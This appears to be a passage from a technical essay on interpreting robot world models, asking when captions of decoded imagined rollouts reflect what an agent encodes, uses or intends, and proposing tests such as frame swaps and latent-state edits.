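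The caption can't carry more information about the latent states than the frames do. Suppose the latent states encode a grip on the handle in half the rollouts and a grip on the rim in the other half, which is one bit of information. If the decoder draws the wrong grip 20% of the time, the frames carry 0.28 bits about it. If the captioner also misidentifies the grip shown in 20% of the clips, the caption agrees with the latent states 68% of the time and carries 0.10 bits.

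The limit doesn't apply if the prompt also contains the planned commands, because the captioner can then take details from them. The inequality also doesn't determine whether a caption is true. A captioner that always writes "rim" for a handle grip and "handle" for a rim grip preserves the full bit, but every caption is false. A captioner that writes "handle" for every clip preserves no information about the grip, but most of its captions are true if the robot usually takes the handle.

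When the latent states don't determine a detail, the decoder or the captioner supplies it based on its training. In "the gripper lifts the white ceramic cup", the latent states may encode only the lift and the cup. The decoder may have added "white" and the captioner "ceramic", but all these words look equally certain to a reader.

### Information the agent does not use

Researchers have dealt with a similar problem in language models. A probe is a small network trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal states. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out that a probe can succeed by learning the task itself. They therefore also train each probe on a control task, in which every word has a random label that the probe can only memorise. If the probe does nearly as well on the random labels, its success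 on the real task is weak evidence about the internal states.

A decoder is a very large probe, so a developer could run a similar control on it. They could assign each cup in the recordings a random colour, recolour the cups only in the target images, and train a copy of the decoder on those images. If the copy draws every cup in its assigned colour, it can look up an object's appearance from its identity. The colours the original decoder draws could then come from its memory too.

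Belinkov (2022), in the review *Probing Classifiers*, also stresses that even a sound probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may never use it. Testing whether the model uses it requires changing the internal states and observing how its behaviour changes.

For example, a Dreamer agent's latent states may encode a red poster behind the cup because the poster covers many pixels the decoder has to reproduce. The caption "a red poster hangs behind the cup" would accurately describe both the frames and the latent states. But if the agent would act the same way with a blue poster or none, the poster doesn't affect its choice.

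Information that affects the plan can also be missing from the decoded frame. An agent may open a closed drawer because its memory encodes that the cup is inside, but the decoded frame shows no cup. Dreamer's critic also assigns each latent state a value, which estimates the reward still to come. Two states with values of 2 and 9 may decode to the same picture, so a captioner could not report the difference.

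### What the caption describes in each kind of system

A planner scores its imagined rollouts before it acts, so a caption of the chosen rollout describes a predicted outcome that influenced the choice, but it doesn't explain why the planner chose that rollout. If all thirteen of DREAMSTEER's candidates lift the cup, "the gripper lifts the cup" is equally true of the twelve it rejected. Barker and Leonetti similarly write that translations of a plan cover the "what" and explanations cover the "why".

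A planner can choose a future for a reason that a caption would not mention. The method in *Test-Time Scaling for World Action Models via Zero-Shot Geometric Evaluation* (2026) compares futures that a world-action model has predicted from several camera views, and chooses among them by how well the views agree geometrically. The caption of the chosen future might be "the gripper lifts the cup", although the method chose it because two camera views placed the cup in the same position.

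To explain a planner's choice, a reader also needs the scores and captions of the rejected candidates. Whether captions can explain the choice also depends on what the system scores. DREAMSTEER's critic scores decoded frames, so any difference that affects its scores must be in those frames. DINO-WM's planner compares feature vectors rather than decoded frames, so the difference that decided the choice may not be visible in any frame.

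#### Policies that do not search

When a policy acts without comparing futures, a caption describes a forecast, not a weighing of options. *Fast-WAM* (2026) tested how much such a policy needs the forecast. Its model learns to predict video during training but skips this step when it acts. The model performed competitively with the best existing systems in simulation and on real tasks, and ran over four times faster than world-action models that generate a future first. According to *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026), Fast-WAM's performance dropped more when its developers removed video prediction from training than when they skipped it during use. An observer could still generate and caption a video from such a model, but the policy would have chosen its action without that video.

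In other policies, the predicted future influences the action. *iWAM* (2026) reports that policies like Fast-WAM's generalise worse to new situations than those that derive their actions from a generated future. *GlanceWAM* (2026) describes a compromise in which the policy predicts a single latent frame a few seconds ahead and uses it to compute the robot's actions. This policy succeeded more often than Fast-WAM on real robots. A caption of that frame would describe something that helped determine the action.

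The imagined future can also influence the action even if the model doesn't turn it into images. The robot model LAWA, described in *Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models* (2026), drops its video predictions during use. It generates the robot's actions together with compact codes that represent changes in the scene. The paper calls these codes "intentions", but there are no frames to caption.

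#### Separate simulators

When the world model is a separate simulator, the caption describes the simulator's forecast, and the policy under test may not have predicted anything.

If a VLM then answers questions about the future, the text can also reflect the VLM's own predictions. In *World Models Meet Language Models*, Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained a VLM to decide when to request a clip from the video model Helios, whether to trust the clip, and how to answer. In tests, the VLM accepted 92.3% of good clips, 13.8% of physically inconsistent ones and 9.0% of corrupted ones.

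The VLM answered 88.7% of questions correctly with good clips and 63.0% with corrupted ones. The questions may not have been equally difficult in both groups, but the VLM could clearly answer many of them from the first image. Its statement that a cup will fall may therefore be based on Helios's prediction or on its own reasoning, and the reader needs to know whether the VLM accepted the clip.

### An agent that uses its own descriptions

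*Train an Imaginative Agent* (2026) presents Agima, an agent whose generated text can affect its choices. A single model proposes actions, generates images of their outcomes and evaluates those outcomes in text. The images and text stay in the model's input as it continues to plan.

The team tested whether the agent uses its images by replacing them during planning. The tasks included Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes in which one wrong push can make a solution impossible. The agent received a real image only after every five actions. The table shows how often it succeeded:

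| Images available during planning | Sokoban | Pacman | Maze | Pushing a T-shaped block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own predictions | 40% | 37% | 40% | 18% |
| Plain grey images | 1% | 0% | 8% | 1% |
| Latest real image, repeated | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| True images of the outcomes | 43% | 81% | 69% | 47% |
| None (a separately trained model) | 2% | 1% | 23% | 1% |

The collapse with grey images overstates how much the agent depends on its predictions, because the agent had not learned to plan with grey images. In the maze, it did worse with grey images than the model trained to work without images. The results with true images are better evidence that the agent uses what the images show. True images look like the agent's training images and differ from its predictions mainly in accuracy, yet they more than doubled its success in Pacman.

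The agent's written judgements also became closely linked to its choices after the team trained it further on Sokoban, with a reward for each solved puzzle. It then usually imagined one plan, judged the result, and imagined another only if it had judged that the first would fail. When the team carried out the rejected first plans on four sets of difficult puzzles, 95.5% to 100% of them failed. Before this training, the agent often compared two plans, but it had judged the first a failure in only 32% to 58% of those comparisons.

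The sentence "This plan will fail" is therefore much better evidence about Agima's choice than an outside captioner's description would be. But the check covered only plans the agent had rejected, so it doesn't show how often the plans it approved would work. The agent might also choose directly from the image, regardless of its written judgement. Changing "fail" to "succeed" before the agent continues would test this. If the agent still starts a second plan, the word did not control the choice.

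This training rewarded only solving the puzzle and adjusted only the text. It didn't require the text to be clear or truthful to a human reader, so a word could gradually lose its ordinary meaning as long as the agent kept solving puzzles. However, the rejected plans did fail, which suggests that the text's judgements of failure had kept their ordinary meaning.

### Why accuracy against outcomes is not enough

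Researchers usually compare a description with what happens when the agent acts. This can penalise a correct description of the plan and reward a false one:

| World model predicts | Caption | Real outcome | Matches the outcome | True of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gripper lifts the cup | "Lifts the cup" | Lifts the cup | Yes | Yes |
| The gripper lifts the cup | "Lifts the cup" | Misses the cup | No | Yes |
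| The gripper lifts the cup | "Misses the cup" | Misses the cup | Yes | No |

Suppose the world model is right in 70% of rollouts. A captioner that reports every prediction correctly will score 70% against real outcomes. Another captioner that ignores the predictions and forecasts the outcome from experience might score 85%. The second captioner forecasts better but gives no information about the plan. Training a captioner on real outcomes, as Wu and colleagues did with FOREWARN's latent reader, can push it toward forecasting outcomes instead of reporting predictions.

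Barker and Leonetti face this problem because they score each translation by how many short word sequences it shares with a description of the real events. A high score on a detailed description is good evidence that the prediction and the translation were both right, but a low score could come from an error in either.

Cases where the prediction and the outcome differ are the most informative. A developer could create them by training a world model on simulated recordings in which cups never slip, then testing it in a simulator where some do. The world model should predict a successful lift even when the cup slips. A captioner will then report a lift if it describes the plan correctly, and a slip if it forecasts the outcome instead.

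### Tests for the captioning chain

The easiest test is for the developer to give the VLM only the first image and the task, without the predicted rollout, and ask what will happen. If a detail appears in these captions as often as in captions written with the rollout, the VLM did not need the rollout to produce it.

Such guesses can be very accurate. In *Thinking Ahead*, Gong, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked 13 VLMs about the future of traffic scenes, giving them three seconds of earlier video and the car's recorded path. Two were right 97.5% of the time about whether the car would change lanes, probably because cars rarely do. The caption "the car stays in its lane" would therefore be nearly as accurate without a world model. Without special training, none of the VLMs got more than 24.4% right on questions about hypothetical manoeuvres, such as what would happen if the car turned left.

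Methods that describe a language model's internal states in words have the same weakness. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, for some tasks, the describing model could apparently have worked out everything in the descriptions from the original input. A caption that beats the guess from the first image is better evidence that the prediction contributed something.

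#### Swapping the frames

A second test replaces the decoded frames with those of another rollout. Gong and colleagues did this with predictions from two driving world models. The correct predictions had improved many of the VLMs' answers, but predictions for a different, randomly chosen scene lowered accuracy below the level without predictions in every category of question. The improvement therefore depended on the content of the predictions, not simply on having more images.

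Video of a different street is a crude replacement. A more precise test for a robot's plan uses two rollouts from the same starting image, one in which the robot grips the handle and one in which it grips the rim. If the caption still mentions the handle when the rim rollout replaces the handle rollout, that detail probably came from the starting image or the captioner's expectations. The test should use the same VLM as the finished system, since Gong and colleagues warn that their results depend on which VLM interprets the predictions.

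#### Changing one feature of the latent state

The first two tests trace the text back to the frames but do not reach the agent's choice. For that, the developer has to change the latent state itself. One way is to collect latent states with each type of grip, average each group, and move a handle state towards the rim states:

$$\hat z' = \hat z + \alpha\,(\mu_{\text{rim}} - \mu_{\text{handle}})$$

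Here $\mu_{\text{rim}}$ and $\mu_{\text{handle}}$ are the two averages, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The developer decodes and captions $\hat z'$, and also passes it to the part of the agent that scores plans or selects actions:

| Caption changes | Agent's choice changes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The grip reaches the text, and the agent uses it |
| Yes | No | The grip reaches the text, but the agent ignores it here |
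| No | Yes | The agent uses something that the text omits |
| No | No | The change was too small, or the grip affects neither |

A large change can produce a latent state unlike any the agent has encountered, and the agent may choose differently for that reason alone. The developer should also try random changes of the same size, which should have less effect. The averages may also differ in more than the grip. For example, if the recordings of rim grips mostly show taller cups, the change will also alter the cup's height.

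#### Captioning several futures

When the world model's predictions are random draws, one caption can't show the probability the model assigns to an event. Barker and Leonetti tested their translator in a simulated world where teleporters send the agent to random places. They sampled and translated 30 rollouts from each starting state, then compared how often each destination appeared in the text with its true probability.

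Barker and Leonetti measured the difference by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If a teleporter leads north or east with equal probability, and 18 of the 30 translations mention north, the distance is 0.1. With 30 rollouts, even a perfect world model and translator would produce an average distance of about 0.07 by chance. They found that the translations matched the true probabilities "somewhat accurately".

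Matching frequencies do not show that each translation is right. If rollouts went north and east equally often, a translator that swapped the two words would still produce matching frequencies. The developer also has to check individual captions against the rollouts they describe, for instance by comparing them with the decoded frames.

### Does joint training settle the matter?

The best argument for trusting the captions applies to agents such as Dreamer, which learn their decoder and latent states together. A latent vector has no meaning apart from how other networks use it. Since the decoder helped shape the vector, the image it produces is arguably what the latent state means, rather than an outside interpretation.

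This is a good reason to prefer a jointly trained decoder to one added later, at least for latent states like those in training. But the reward predictor shaped the latent states too. If the decoder produces an image of a lifted cup while the reward predictor outputs no reward for lifting it, joint training is no reason to trust the image over the reward prediction.

The actor and critic also read the latent states directly, so deleting Dreamer's decoder after training would not change the agent's actions. In Agima, the generated images are part of the input that determines the next action, so the argument is stronger there.

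Barker and Leonetti's results also suggest that joint training matters less than the argument implies. They trained their translator both with and without adjusting the latent states to make them easier to translate. The translations were similarly accurate either way, so accurate translation didn't require adjusting the latent states. However, they compared the two methods in only three simulated environments and did not test whether the agent used the information in the translations.

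The argument has to be checked for each feature. If changing a latent state from a handle grip to a rim grip changes the decoded frames, the predicted reward and the chosen action as expected, the picture of the grip is a good guide to what the agent uses. That result would not show the same for the cup's colour or the poster behind it.

### From a lifted cup to an intention

Even when the agent's plan includes a lifted cup, the lift may be a side effect. Suppose a robot raises a tray with a cup on it. The frames show the cup rising, the latent states encode it, and the outcome matches the prediction. But if the robot would choose the same movement with no cup on the tray, lifting the cup was not its goal.

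In a practical sense, an agent intends to lift the cup if it selects actions because they lead to that result and adapts them when circumstances change. For example, it should reach for the cup's new position if someone moves it, or try the rim if the handle is blocked. Even an accurate caption of one rollout can't show that the agent has this kind of intention.

Each claim in the table below needs its own evidence. A forecast of the real outcome can be reliable even when nobody knows why the agent chose the action, so showing that the forecast is reliable does not support the claims in the two rows after it.

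| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "The frames show a lifted cup" | People see the lift in the decoded frames |
| "The latent states encode a lifted cup" | The decoder passes checks on similar states, and changing the lift in the latent states changes the frames accordingly |
| "The world model predicts that these actions will lift the cup" | The lift appears in most sampled rollouts of these actions, and disappears when the actions change so that the gripper stays open |
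| "The robot will lift the cup" | Similar predictions have usually come true on the real robot, including those that the planner selected |
| "The agent chose these actions because it predicted a lift" | The prediction was available to the agent when it chose, and removing the lift from the prediction changes the choice |
| "The agent intends to lift the cup" | In many altered situations, the agent finds other ways to lift the cup, and it stops trying once the cup is up |
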